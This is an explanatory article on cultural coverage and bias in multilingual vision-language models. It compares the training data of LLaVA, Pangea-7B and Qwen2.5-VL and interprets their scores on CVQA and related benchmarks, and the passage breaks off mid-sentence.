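# Cultural bias and coverage in multilingual vision-language models

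## What vision-language models are and what cultural coverage means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, or matches images with texts. VLMs describe photographs, read menus and answer questions about images, and they do this better for some countries, languages and income groups than for others. For example, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) report in *No Filter* that a model trained only on images with English captions labelled a picture of Iran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower, which is in Canada. An English-only model also mistook São Paulo's cathedral for the Notre-Dame Basilica of Montreal. A model of the same design trained on captions in many languages identified both correctly.

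The two towers do look alike, so the error probably has more to do with which towers were named in the training captions than with how well the model processes images. This is a matter of cultural coverage, which is how much of a group's places, objects, practices and language appears in a model's training data. Whether thin coverage causes poor answers in general is harder to establish than this example suggests, because several parts of a model and several kinds of data affect how it answers a question about a photograph.

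### How an image becomes an answer

The model that mislabelled the tower was of the simpler kind, which compares a picture with a list of names and chooses the closest. Models that write answers usually have three parts. The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns them into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that summarise what the patches contain. The connector, a small network, converts those vectors into a form the language model can process. The language model then takes them together with the words of the question and writes the answer piece by piece.

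LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, has about the simplest connector possible, a single matrix:

H = W × Z

Here Z is the encoder's output, W is a matrix adjusted during training, and H is a sequence of vectors the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then treats the picture as extra word-like items in its input. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL uses a slightly more complex method, described in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025). It joins the vectors of each group of four neighbouring patches, so that the language model has fewer items to process, and passes the joined vectors through a two-layer network.

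A vision-language model can name the Milad Tower in a photo only if its image encoder produces different vectors for it than for the CN Tower, its connector preserves that difference, and its language model has learned the name and links it to those vectors. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these steps failed.

### Where training can add or lose cultural knowledge

Encoders commonly start with image-text pretraining, which uses very large sets of images paired with text, mostly from the web. The best-known recipe is CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Its training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns to match images with their captions. For a batch of N images and their N captions, one encoder turns each image into a vector, another does the same for each caption, and the model scores the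 similarity of all N × N combinations. Training raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers the scores of the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion false pairs.

An encoder trained this way learns the distinctions made in the captions. If the captions call a dozen regional breads "bread", training does little to reward the encoder for telling them apart. What it learns also depends on which pairs are collected. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. A festival whose name seldom appears there was less likely to have its own query, though it could still be included through another word in its caption.

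The language model is pretrained separately, on text alone. Much of what a VLM can say about a dish or a ceremony (when people eat it, who attends, what it means) may come from that text rather than from images. A model could therefore write a decent paragraph about a festival and still fail to recognise a photograph of it.

The next stage, connector alignment, links the encoder to the language model. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues froze both and trained only the connector, W, on images with short captions. W can preserve or blur the distinctions the encoder makes, but it can't add new ones. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) proposes two ways to measure this blurring. One checks how many of an image's nearest neighbours remain its neighbours after passing through the connector, and the other trains a separate model to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. Both concern images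 in general, so they don't show whether the loss is greater for images from poorly covered places.

Instruction tuning comes last and trains the model on examples of requests paired with good answers. Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write LLaVA's examples from photo captions and lists of the objects in each photo with their positions. If a caption calls a sari a dress, the resulting questions are about a dress. Liu and colleagues also kept the encoder frozen at this stage. The Qwen Team did the same for Qwen2.5-VL, both in instruction tuning and in the preference training that follows it, which steers the model towards answers that people prefer. With the encoder frozen, late training can teach a model to make better use of the distinctions the encoder already makes, but it cannot repair the encoder, so the early web data deserves as much attention as the later, more carefully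 written examples.

### Four kinds of coverage

"Coverage" can refer to languages, the places shown in images, the concepts that have names, or the kind of supervision the training data provides. A model may do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

The languages a model supports are the easiest part of its coverage to count, but the count can mislead. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions about images from 30 countries. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. With questions in English, mBLIP, which covers 96 languages, scored 31% in one version and 39% in another. InstructBLIP, an English-only model built from the same earlier model, scored 49%. M-CLIP, which covers 68 languages, scored 38%, against 43% for the English-only CLIP. These scores show that a model can handle many languages and still do poorly on questions about the places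 where people speak them. I would not read them as evidence that extra languages do harm, because the models also differ in size and components.

A test can also include many languages but represent their cultures poorly. XM3600 has captions in 36 languages, but Pouget and colleagues judged that tourists probably took most of its non-Western photographs. Of the 100 images for the Arab world, 12 were of cars.

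Concern about where training images come from is older than VLMs. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues traced the origins of photographs in ImageNet and Open Images, two labelled collections used to train many image classifiers. Among the images they could locate, about 45% of ImageNet's and 32% of Open Images' came from the United States, while China and India supplied 1 to 2% each. When raters in Hyderabad sent in pictures of bridegrooms, a classifier trained on ImageNet was likely to label them as chain mail armour. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues found that ImageNet, Open Images and COCO (the source of the images behind LLaVA's instructions) all undersampled Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. They also tested six recognition systems on household items and found that average accuracy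 was about 15 points higher for items from the United States than for items from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

Web-scale datasets are still geographically skewed. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined English captions for 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three large datasets. Of the captions that gave a location, 48.0% pointed to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. A country's share had a correlation of 0.82 with its GDP. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%. These figures exclude images whose captions don't give a location, and people may well leave the location out more often when it seems obvious to them.

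A caption can name a country even when the image shows none of its people. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, captions mention China more than any other country, but only 23% of the images with captions mentioning China show a person, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025).

Named concepts raise a subtler problem, because a label can describe what an object is for rather than what it is. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) points out that Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from families at many income levels, labels a picture of a straw mat "bed". A model that answers "mat" is correct, but a strict scorer would mark it wrong. DeVries and colleagues noticed similar cases, including pots for keeping things cool that were labeled "refrigerators". They traced part of the problem to building datasets from lists of English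 words. Such lists omit garments and ceremonies that have no English name, and a word that does translate, like "wedding", returns different pictures when searched in Hindi than in English.

Training data also differs in the kind of supervision it provides, meaning what each example teaches. Web captions mostly name things, so a training set could hold a million photographs captioned "Diwali" without one example that explains who lights the lamps or why. Translated instructions add a language but keep the original pictures and choice of questions. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 375 papers, describes machine translation as one way researchers expand datasets across languages. Culture-specific questions cover things that locals know and captions omit. Preference data records which of several answers people find better or less offensive. *On The Conceptualization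 and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) describes examples of these last two for text-only models: a set of 430,000 synthetic instructions on subjects such as history and religion, and a preference dataset that targets cultural insensitivity.

### What stands in for a culture

Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, understand culture broadly as the learned behaviours and symbolic systems that shape how people live together. On that view, naming the objects in a picture is only the coarsest level of understanding it. For example, a photograph might show a hand making a circle with thumb and forefinger, a gesture that means "OK" in the United States but is deeply offensive in Turkey or Brazil.

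Researchers cannot draw a random sample from a symbolic system such as culture, so they use proxies. Chakraborty and colleagues, whose survey also covers text-only work, record the proxies each paper uses, such as language or country. They find that creators of cultural datasets rely more on these coarse proxies than on social science frameworks. VLM studies usually treat countries or country-language pairs, such as Indonesia-Javanese, as cultural groups and compare results across them. Romero and colleagues use 39 such pairs and also limit the content to common-ground knowledge, which people in a region generally share.

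Treating culture as common ground is workable, but it leaves out a lot, including what only a minority knows. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, object that national groups obscure ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within a country. They criticise one benchmark for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and another for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere. A benchmark's answer key can also become outdated as customs change.

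The grouping is a choice. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) pools CVQA's pairs into one group for all of India, one for all of Indonesia and one for everything in Spanish, which includes both Spain and Mexico. Country comparisons still have some value, since a large difference between two countries needs explaining, but results can vary widely within each country even when the difference between the two is small.

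"Bias" also has several meanings. Bhandari, who reviewed 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias, points out that calling a system biased is a value judgement, and concludes that the literature fails to define the term accurately. The definitions in those papers range from weaker performance on non-Western data to stereotypical associations. Bias can mean that a model is poor at recognising a group's landmarks, food, tools and customs, or that it stereotypes the group's people. *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies stereotyping by asking four models to match photographs of faces to countries, and finds stereotyped links between racial appearance and place. Pouget and colleagues study recognition and explicitly set stereotypes aside. A model could identify every dish in a Lagos market and still associate Nigerian faces with crime, so better recognition does not guarantee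 less stereotyping.

### Measuring the gaps

The basic quantity is group accuracy:

accuracy of group g = correct answers for g ÷ questions about g

The cultural gap is the difference in a model's performance between cultural groups on comparable tasks. The simplest version subtracts the worst group from the best:

cultural gap = highest group accuracy − lowest group accuracy

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, use this measure for world regions, because average accuracy can hide poor results for some of them. A second version uses every group. It is the standard deviation, where G is the number of groups:

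spread = √( sum of (group accuracy − mean accuracy)² ÷ G )

The English-local gap compares two languages on the same questions:

English-local gap of g = accuracy in English − accuracy in the local language

With invented numbers for three groups:

| Group | English questions | Local-language questions | English-local gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| B | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
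| C | 50% | 35% | 15 points |

In English, the mean is 65%, the cultural gap is 30 points, and the spread is about 12. In the local languages, the cultural gap grows to 43 points. Another model that scored 70%, 70% and 55% in English would have the same mean but only half the cultural gap.

These figures are easy to over-interpret. The gap between the best and worst groups depends on only those two groups, and it tends to grow with the number of groups even when the model is equally accurate on all of them. If a model's true accuracy were 50% on each of 39 groups, with 200 questions per group, chance alone would produce a gap of around 15 points. The comparison also assumes that the groups' questions are similarly difficult, but when a different team writes each group's set, as in CVQA, one team may have written harder questions.

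A small gap between a model's English and local-language scores can mean that it does poorly in both. The weaker version of mBLIP scored 31.3% on CVQA in English and 30.9% in the local languages, neither far above guessing.

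## What LLaVA, Pangea-7B and Qwen2.5-VL were trained on

Training data may explain differences in scores between countries or languages. LLaVA's makers trained it on questions and answers about images, all in English. Pangea-7B's makers used 39 languages and built a large dataset specifically for cultural coverage. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-VL on far more data than either, but has published only a general description of that data.

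### LLaVA

Liu and colleagues built the first LLaVA in 2023 from CLIP's vision encoder and Vicuna, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. They trained the connector between the two on 595,000 pairs filtered from CC3M, a collection of web images with English captions. They turned each pair into a short exchange in which the user asks for a brief description of the image and the original caption is the answer.

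LLaVA's instruction tuning used 158,000 examples that GPT-4 wrote from the captions and object positions in COCO. These were 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. The conversations covered what objects a photo contains, how many there are, where they are and what they are doing. For one of the reasoning questions, GPT-4 received five captions about people packing luggage into an SUV in an underground car park, along with the coordinates of the people and bags, and wrote a question about the challenges the people face.

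*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the original LLaVA's single-matrix connector with a two-layer network, used a higher-resolution CLIP encoder and expanded instruction tuning to 665,000 examples. Most of the new examples came from academic datasets for answering questions about images, reading text in them and locating objects. Several of these datasets, including VQAv2 and RefCOCO, reuse COCO's photographs, so the extra data expanded the set of questions more than the range of places shown.

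All of LLaVA-1.5's visual instructions are in English. Its multilingual material comes from ShareGPT, a set of text-only conversations between users and ChatGPT that supplied 40,000 examples, or about 6% of the instruction data. Liu and colleagues think these conversations partly explain why the model can reply in the language of the question, though its Korean remained weak.

They also found that training on a random half of the mixture gave more than 98% of the full mixture's performance. This probably doesn't extend to cultural coverage, because none of their tests was designed to measure knowledge of particular places, and a random half of a dataset leaves out about half of the things that appear in it only once.

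*LLaVA-NeXT* (LLaVA team, 2024), the next version, raised the number of instruction examples to 760,000 and quadrupled the number of pixels the model could take in. The team also trained the whole model during instruction tuning, including the encoder, which the first LLaVA had kept frozen. Some of the new answers came from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, so they could mention things the captions left out. Another 15,000 examples began as requests that people had sent to LLaVA's public demo. These are the closest thing in LLaVA's data to a sample of what users want to know, but the announcement doesn't break them down by country.

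LLaVA-NeXT, also called LLaVA-1.6, reuses the connector from LLaVA-1.5. The LLaVA team's model card for one version lists 558,000 image-caption pairs for alignment, with images from three web collections (LAION, CC and SBU) and captions by BLIP, an image-captioning model. Such captions are often cleaner than the text people attach to images on the web, but they are also likely to leave out names, since BLIP can name a festival only if it recognises it.

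LLaVA-NeXT comes in versions built on different language models: Vicuna in two sizes, Mistral-7B, and a 34-billion-parameter model based on Yi. All were trained on the same English-only image data, but their performance in Chinese differed greatly. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the Vicuna-7B version scored 67.4% in English and 60.6% on a Chinese translation of the questions. The Mistral version scored 68.7% and 61.2%, and the Yi version scored 79.3% and 79.0%.

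The Yi version is about five times larger than the other two, so size may account for part of the improvement. But the gap nearly disappears, which suggests that a VLM can get most of its Chinese ability from a bilingual language model, without any Chinese image data. The Chinese test is a translation of the English one, so the improvement doesn't show that the model knows more about China.

In a follow-up post, the LLaVA team (2024) applied the same recipe to other language models, including Qwen. The team compared each model's score on MMLU, a text-only knowledge test, with its results on four image tests covering college subjects, mathematics, science diagrams and everyday chat. None of these concerns culture. "LLaVA" in a results table can refer to several models, and the version number alone doesn't identify the language model.

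### Pangea-7B

In *PANGEA*, Yue, Song and colleagues (2024) set out to correct the English and Western focus of models like LLaVA. Their model, Pangea-7B, has LLaVA-NeXT's architecture and a CLIP encoder, and they aligned its connector on LLaVA's 558,000 pairs. They changed the language model to Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct and replaced the instruction data with PangeaIns, about 6 million examples in 39 languages. During instruction tuning they trained the whole model, but they set the encoder's learning rate to a tenth of the rate for the other parts, so it could adapt to the new images only slowly.

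Yue and colleagues tested several ratios before settling on about 40% English for PangeaIns. Roughly a quarter of the dataset, 1.5 million examples, comes from a pipeline for cultural content. The rest is English instructions, translations of English instructions and existing datasets in other languages.

Pangea-7B's developers first tried translating the data with NLLB-3B, an open translation model, but it struggled with complex instructions and mishandled programming keywords. They switched to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did slightly better than GPT-4o in a small human evaluation. Another program then repaired or dropped examples with mismatched turns or missing answer options.

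These corrections deal only with the form of the examples, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the translated data is still "Anglo-centric" in its concepts. The translations also seem to cover fewer than half of the languages, because Yue and colleagues mention 17 languages besides English in an experiment on this part of the data.

Existing datasets added about 253,000 Vietnamese examples on documents and text in images, along with Chinese, Japanese, Russian and French examples on subjects ranging from medical images to tables. Low-resource languages without such datasets got no examples from this step, so they depended more heavily on the cultural pipeline.

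### Pangea's cultural data, step by step

The pipeline starts with 10 million images from LAION-Multi, a multilingual collection of web images and their alt text, the descriptions that web pages attach to images. Yue and colleagues note that these descriptions are often short and noisy, and that the images don't necessarily represent the people who speak the language of the description. A sample of the web also misses things that people seldom photograph or post.

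Automatic filters then removed duplicates, images of the wrong size or shape, sexual or offensive content, and text that was too short or too long. Filters for offensive language can wrongly flag harmless words in languages they cover poorly. Another filter used a CLIP model to score how well each image matched its text, and removed poor matches. If the name of a dish was rare in CLIP's training data, a correct description containing that name could get a low score and be removed. Any such losses would affect subjects on which CLIP was already weak, and Pangea's own encoder is a CLIP model.

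Next, Yue and colleagues gave the alt text to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, without the image. Llama had three tasks:

- rate the quality of the description from 1 to 5, with anything below 4 discarded;
- assign it to one of 11 subjects, such as food, sport, or tradition, art and history;
- name the country whose culture it relates to, or answer "no specific country".

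The quality score favours detailed, polished descriptions, which museums, shops and news sites are more likely to write than families. Llama may also give lower ratings to good descriptions in languages it handles badly. Because it never received the images, it could rate a detailed description of the wrong picture highly, although the CLIP filter should have removed some of these mismatches.

The country question caused the largest loss that can be traced to a single rule, removing the roughly 60% of images that had no specific country. The prompt gives a text about the Tokyo Skytree and cherry blossoms as an example of a strong link to a country. It also includes a warning that a text in a country's official language isn't necessarily about that country, which is a sensible way to exclude ordinary product pages.

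But the rule also excludes many images of everyday life. Someone in Dhaka who posts a picture of a sister's wedding has little reason to add that it took place in Bangladesh, whereas a travel site would mention the country. The remaining data therefore probably leans towards landmarks, national symbols and descriptions written for outsiders. A single country label also can't represent Kurdish culture, which spans several countries.

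Yue and colleagues then reduced the number of images on very common subjects, such as objects, materials and clothing. This presumably removed many product photos, as intended. But Llama's list puts objects, materials and clothing in one category, so reducing that category affects images of handwoven saris as well as phone cases.

A final check removed 30% of the remaining images because they would no longer download or had other problems, leaving about 1 million, a tenth of the original sample. Small local websites may well go offline sooner than those of large organisations, in which case this check would also favour images from large organisations.

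Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new captions for the surviving images. It received each image with its alt text, a language to write in, and Llama's guesses about the country and subject. Yue and colleagues illustrate the value of the alt text with a photograph of a man in front of a model castle. Without the alt text, Gemini described a man in a dark suit and a castle like those in Disney fairy tales. With the alt text, it identified the president of the Walt Disney Company and a model of Shanghai Disneyland.

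The same photograph has Russian alt text and a new Russian caption, but it shows an American executive and a Chinese theme park. The pipeline therefore added Russian text to the cultural data without adding anything about Russia. A count of examples by language could overstate how much the dataset covers the places where people speak each language.

The country hints could also introduce errors. If Llama wrongly linked a description to Japan, Gemini's prompt included the hint that the image might be related to Japan, and some versions also included a request for culturally relevant details. Gemini could correct the mistake from the image or give a plausible but false explanation.

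Finally, Gemini wrote up to two questions and answers per image, in the caption's language. The prompt offers 13 types of task, including creative writing, data analysis, coding and cultural interpretation. If Gemini had picked two types at random for every image, about 15% of the images would have a question on cultural interpretation. The actual share could be much higher or lower. In PangeaIns, "cultural" describes how Yue and colleagues selected the images, and many of the questions may be about something else.

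The prompt for this last step includes the caption but has no place for the image. Gemini must still write answers that rely on visual details, without mentioning the caption. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's first instructions in a similar way, though Pangea's captions are much richer. Any mistake in a caption becomes part of the answer treated as correct, so Pangea-7B learns it as a fact about the picture.

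Yue and colleagues describe no stage of the pipeline at which people from the countries concerned checked the captions or answers. The biases discussed here are therefore possibilities, and their size can't be determined from the pipeline's description alone. Most of them would favour things that the web already covers well and that existing models already recognise. The pipeline could still be a large improvement on LLaVA's data, which has no cultural component.

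### Qwen2.5-VL and its successor

The Qwen Team trained Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder from scratch on DataComp, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, and some in-house datasets. How researchers filter such a collection, especially whether they keep only English captions, affects which places remain in it. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* gives no breakdown of the encoder's data by language or country.

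Qwen2.5-VL then went through three phases of pretraining on a total of about 4.1 trillion tokens, the small units of text or image that a model processes. The previous version, Qwen2-VL, used 1.2 trillion.

1. In the first phase (1.5 trillion tokens), only the encoder changed. The data consisted of image captions, visual knowledge and images of text.
2. The second phase (2 trillion) trained the whole model and added plain text, web documents that mix text and images, image questions, video and tasks on computer screens.
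3. The third phase (0.6 trillion) added long videos and documents.

The visual knowledge includes identifying celebrities, landmarks, plants and animals, and is probably an important source of the model's cultural coverage. Readers of the report cannot tell which cultures the celebrities and landmarks come from. An internal model also scored the mixed web documents on text quality and on how well the text and images fit together. This could favour professional publications, much as Llama's ratings did for Pangea.

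The Qwen Team is more specific about the data for reading text in images. Besides Chinese and English, the data covers French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. Six of these ten are European, and none is native to South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. The list is little evidence of what else the model knows. Qwen2.5-VL may be unable to read a shop sign in Hindi and still know a good deal about India from English captions.

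Qwen2.5-VL's instruction tuning used about 2 million examples, half of them text only. They are mainly in Chinese and English, with a smaller number in other languages. The questions came mostly from open datasets, along with purchased data and queries collected online. The Qwen Team then filtered the examples with rules and with reward models from the Qwen2.5-VL series, which scored answers on correctness and other qualities. A true answer about a little-known custom could get a low score because the reward model lacked information about it.

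For tasks that require reasoning, the team also discarded generated answers that switched between languages. This makes the training data more consistent, but it leaves fewer examples of the language mixing that is routine for many bilingual people.

The last stage of Qwen2.5-VL's training was direct preference optimisation. Each example contains a preferred and a rejected answer, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. The Qwen Team aimed to match human preferences but didn't specify whose, which matters more for questions of taste or offence than for naming a building.

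According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the next generation of the model can read text in 39 languages besides Chinese and English, up from ten. To expand the coverage, the team created about 30 million synthetic images of text and added over a million real ones. On the team's own test, Qwen3-VL exceeded 70% accuracy in 32 of the 39 languages, a level the team considers good enough for practical use.

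Qwen3-VL can read text in images in 39 languages, a substantial advance for anyone who wants to photograph a form or a menu and ask what it says. Pangea also covers 39 languages, but that figure counts the languages in its instructions, not those it can read in images.

Chinese and English still dominate the rest of the training data. The web captions are mostly in those two languages, and the documents that mix text and images come from Chinese and English websites. The tuning data, now about 1.2 million examples, is also mainly in Chinese and English, with some material in other languages.

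The Qwen Team made two sampling choices with opposite effects on cultural coverage. For a dataset of named things, such as landmarks, foods and animals, it sampled prominent ones more heavily than rare ones, which gives the model a stronger signal about the Eiffel Tower than about a village shrine. For its caption data, the team grouped images by appearance and added examples in sparsely filled areas. That could help with unfamiliar objects from poorly covered countries, but only if they look different from everything else, so it wouldn't help with a local bread that resembles other breads.

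The team also trained Qwen3-VL to use image and text search when it encounters something unfamiliar. Search lets a model identify a shrine missing from its training data if the web has a good page about it. Search also makes test scores harder to relate to training data, so anyone comparing Qwen3-VL with older models needs to know whether it was on.

### What differs between the three

The table compares the versions with about 7 billion parameters.

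| | LLaVA-NeXT | Pangea-7B | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP, further trained during instruction tuning | CLIP, further trained at a low learning rate | New encoder, trained from scratch |
| Language model | Vicuna or Mistral | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5 |
| Data volume | 558,000 alignment pairs; 760,000 instructions | 558,000 alignment pairs; about 6 million instructions | About 4.1 trillion tokens of pretraining; about 2 million instructions |
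| Languages | Image data in English; some multilingual text | 39, with about 40% of instructions in English | Instructions mainly in Chinese and English; reads text in ten more languages |
| Cultural data | No dedicated set | 1.5 million examples from about 1 million images | Landmarks, celebrities, plants and animals, with no breakdown by country |
| Supervision | Machine captions, academic datasets, answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4V | Translated instructions, captions and answers by Gemini, existing datasets | Web and synthetic data, filtered instructions, preference training |
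| Openness | Data, code and weights | Data, code and weights | Weights; much of the data is in-house |

The training data volumes aren't directly comparable because LLaVA-NeXT's 1.3 million examples exclude the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP and all the text used to train Vicuna or Mistral. The LLaVA team describes its training data as 100 to 1,000 times smaller than that of other models. That is a fair comparison of training cost, but most of the information about the world in LLaVA probably came from these pretrained components.

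Anyone can download PangeaIns, count its Swahili examples and check them for mistakes, but nobody outside Alibaba can do this with Qwen2.5-VL's in-house data. If Qwen2.5-VL does well on Indonesian food, outsiders can't tell whether it learned from many Indonesian photographs, from text, or from examples that closely resemble the test. LLaVA and Pangea are only partly open to inspection, because OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training pairs and the developers of LLaMA 2, Mistral and Qwen2 haven't released their text collections. Yue and colleagues call Pangea "fully open", but this is true only of the parts they added.

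The three models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. If Qwen2.5-VL beats LLaVA-NeXT on questions about Vietnam, the cause could be its encoder, its language model, the amount of training data, the Vietnamese text in its training images or its preference training. Comparing Qwen2.5-VL with Pangea-7B raises a similar problem, even though their language models belong to the same family.

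LLaVA-NeXT and Pangea-7B are the closest pair, since they share an architecture, a type of encoder and the alignment data. They were built on different language models, however, so differences between them may not come from PangeaIns. Yue and colleagues tested both models and their underlying language models on multilingual tasks without images, such as answering questions and solving mathematics problems. Vicuna averaged 38.7 and the LLaVA-NeXT model built on it 38.9, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct averaged 54.5 and Pangea-7B 54.3. Pangea's entire lead over LLaVA-NeXT on text tasks in languages other than English was therefore already present in Qwen2 before any training on images. Some of Pangea's lead on image questions could have the same origin. Separating this from the effect of the cultural data would require a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Qwen2, or a version of Pangea trained without the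 cultural examples.

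## Benchmark scores across cultures and languages

Benchmarks for multilingual VLMs vary in how much cultural content they include. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) covers 23 of them, ranging from direct translations of English questions to questions that people wrote independently about their own cultures. Researchers need questions and photographs from Kenya to find out what a model knows about Kenya rather than how well it reads Swahili.

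### How CVQA works

CVQA contains 10,374 questions on 5,239 images, divided among 39 country-language pairs with at least 200 questions each. The questions come from annotators familiar with the countries, whom Romero and colleagues recruited through their own research and language networks. About 89% of the annotators had lived in the country concerned for more than 16 years, but most were young, and only about a third were women.

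The annotators worked in four steps:

1. They chose an image for one of ten categories, such as food, sport or public figures. Romero and colleagues urged them to use their own photographs, because a model may have met web images in training. Where that was impractical, they could take pictures from sites with open licences, such as Wikimedia Commons and Flickr.
2. They wrote up to three questions per image in the local language, each with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. A question had to require the image and also make sense without the options.
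3. They translated the question and options into English by hand.
4. A second annotator from the same country-language pair checked the result, looking for mistakes such as questions that had nothing to do with culture.

Some CVQA questions ask only for the name of a dish. Romero and colleagues give an example of a harder question, which asks for the colour of the T-shirt worn by the youngest person in a group. Answering it seems to require no local knowledge, so a CVQA score reflects both cultural knowledge and ordinary skill at interpreting images.

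Romero and colleagues scored models that write answers by giving them the image, the question and four lettered options, then taking as the answer whichever letter the model gave the highest probability. They ran each question with and without the country's name in the prompt, and the name made little difference. LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.6% in English with it and 48.3% without it, and one version of mBLIP did worse with it. If the models had known a lot about a country such as Mongolia but failed to recognise scenes from it, naming the country should have helped more, although many questions probably reveal the country anyway.

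CVQA has no English-centric baseline questions, so it can't measure how far scores for any country trail those for the United States. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the questions are harder for some countries than for others.

### Other tests

Yue and colleagues combined CVQA with 13 other datasets to make PangeaBench, which covers 47 languages and includes some tests without images. Three of its other datasets often appear next to CVQA in discussions of culture:

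- MaRVL shows a model two images and a statement about them, and the model judges whether the statement is true. Native speakers of Indonesian, Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the concepts and pictures. Guessing earns 50%.
- XM100 is a subset of XM3600, the collection with captions in 36 languages. Many of XM3600's images resemble each other, so Yue and colleagues grouped them by caption and picked 100 representative ones. XM100 measures how well a model describes a picture in each language, which is only loosely related to culture.
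- xChat contains open-ended requests about images. People wrote a reference answer and a marking scheme for each request, and a language model uses them to grade the answers from 1 to 5. It measures how useful a model's longer answers are.

ALM-bench tests models in 100 languages. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), which introduces a test for 15 African languages, criticises ALM-bench for relying heavily on model-generated questions and web images. Language models are less likely than local people to write questions about things that models don't know, so ALM-bench may overstate models' abilities.

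### Scores from 2024

Yue and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT, Pangea-7B, Meta's Llama 3.2-11B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the comparison is still a useful guide to what such scores can show. The table gives each model's score in English, followed by its average in the other languages. It includes xGQA, which uses the same everyday photographs in every language, with translated questions.

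| Test | LLaVA-NeXT | Pangea-7B | Llama 3.2-11B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | 55.7 / 42.6 | 64.4 / 57.2 | 70.2 / 61.4 | 79.1 / 79.4 |
| MaRVL | 62.8 / 50.9 | 87.0 / 79.0 | 64.5 / 58.1 | 81.4 / 82.1 |
| xGQA | 64.8 / 37.8 | 64.7 / 60.2 | 55.6 / 45.4 | 55.8 / 51.0 |
| XM100 | 29.3 / 9.4 | 30.4 / 14.2 | 27.6 / 4.5 | 27.7 / 19.1 |
| xChat | 40.5 / 18.9 | 46.0 / 35.8 | 49.0 / 27.8 | 71.0 / 64.4 |

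On CVQA, Pangea's lead over LLaVA-NeXT is:

local languages: 57.2 − 42.6 = 14.6 points

English: 64.4 − 55.7 = 8.7 points

More than half of Pangea's lead over LLaVA-NeXT on local-language questions remains when the questions are in English, so the lead does not come only from a better understanding of other languages. The other 5.9 points arise because LLaVA-NeXT scores 13.1 points lower in local languages than in English, while Pangea scores 7.2 points lower.

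On xGQA, by contrast, the two models tie in English and Pangea leads by 22.4 points in the other languages, so language accounts for its whole lead. The tie also suggests that Pangea isn't simply better at answering questions about pictures. Its English lead on CVQA probably has more to do with knowledge. However, xGQA might not show a general improvement, because models often train on the English dataset it comes from.

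That knowledge could come from Pangea's cultural data or from its language model, Qwen2. LLaVA-OneVision, which Yue and colleagues class as English-centric, also uses Qwen2. In the same results, it scored 65.2% on CVQA in English and 53.7% in local languages. Pangea has no lead over it in English but leads by 3.5 points in local languages. The two models have different encoders and instruction data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cultural data, but it makes Qwen2 a plausible source of much of Pangea's lead over LLaVA-NeXT.

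Llama 3.2 beat Pangea on CVQA by 5.8 points in English and 4.2 in local languages. Meta didn't build it for cultural coverage, but it is the larger model, with 11 billion parameters. A general model with more capacity and data can evidently learn a good deal of cultural knowledge.

Pangea did far better than Llama 3.2 on MaRVL, and beat GPT-4o in English. Its training data, PangeaIns, may partly explain this, because it includes 93,000 examples from NLVR2, an English dataset of paired images and true-or-false statements whose format MaRVL follows. Pangea leads LLaVA-NeXT on MaRVL by 24.2 points in English and 28.1 in the other languages, so most of its lead doesn't depend on the language. LLaVA-NeXT scored 50.9% in the other languages, about the same as random guessing.

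The XM100 scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4o's English captions scored lower than LLaVA-NeXT's, though few people would prefer LLaVA-NeXT's. Caption scores usually depend on how closely the wording matches captions written by people, so short, plain descriptions score well and a good caption that mentions something extra can score lower.

Guessing also compresses the differences on CVQA. Suppose a model knows the answer to some share of the questions and picks at random among the four options for the rest. Then:

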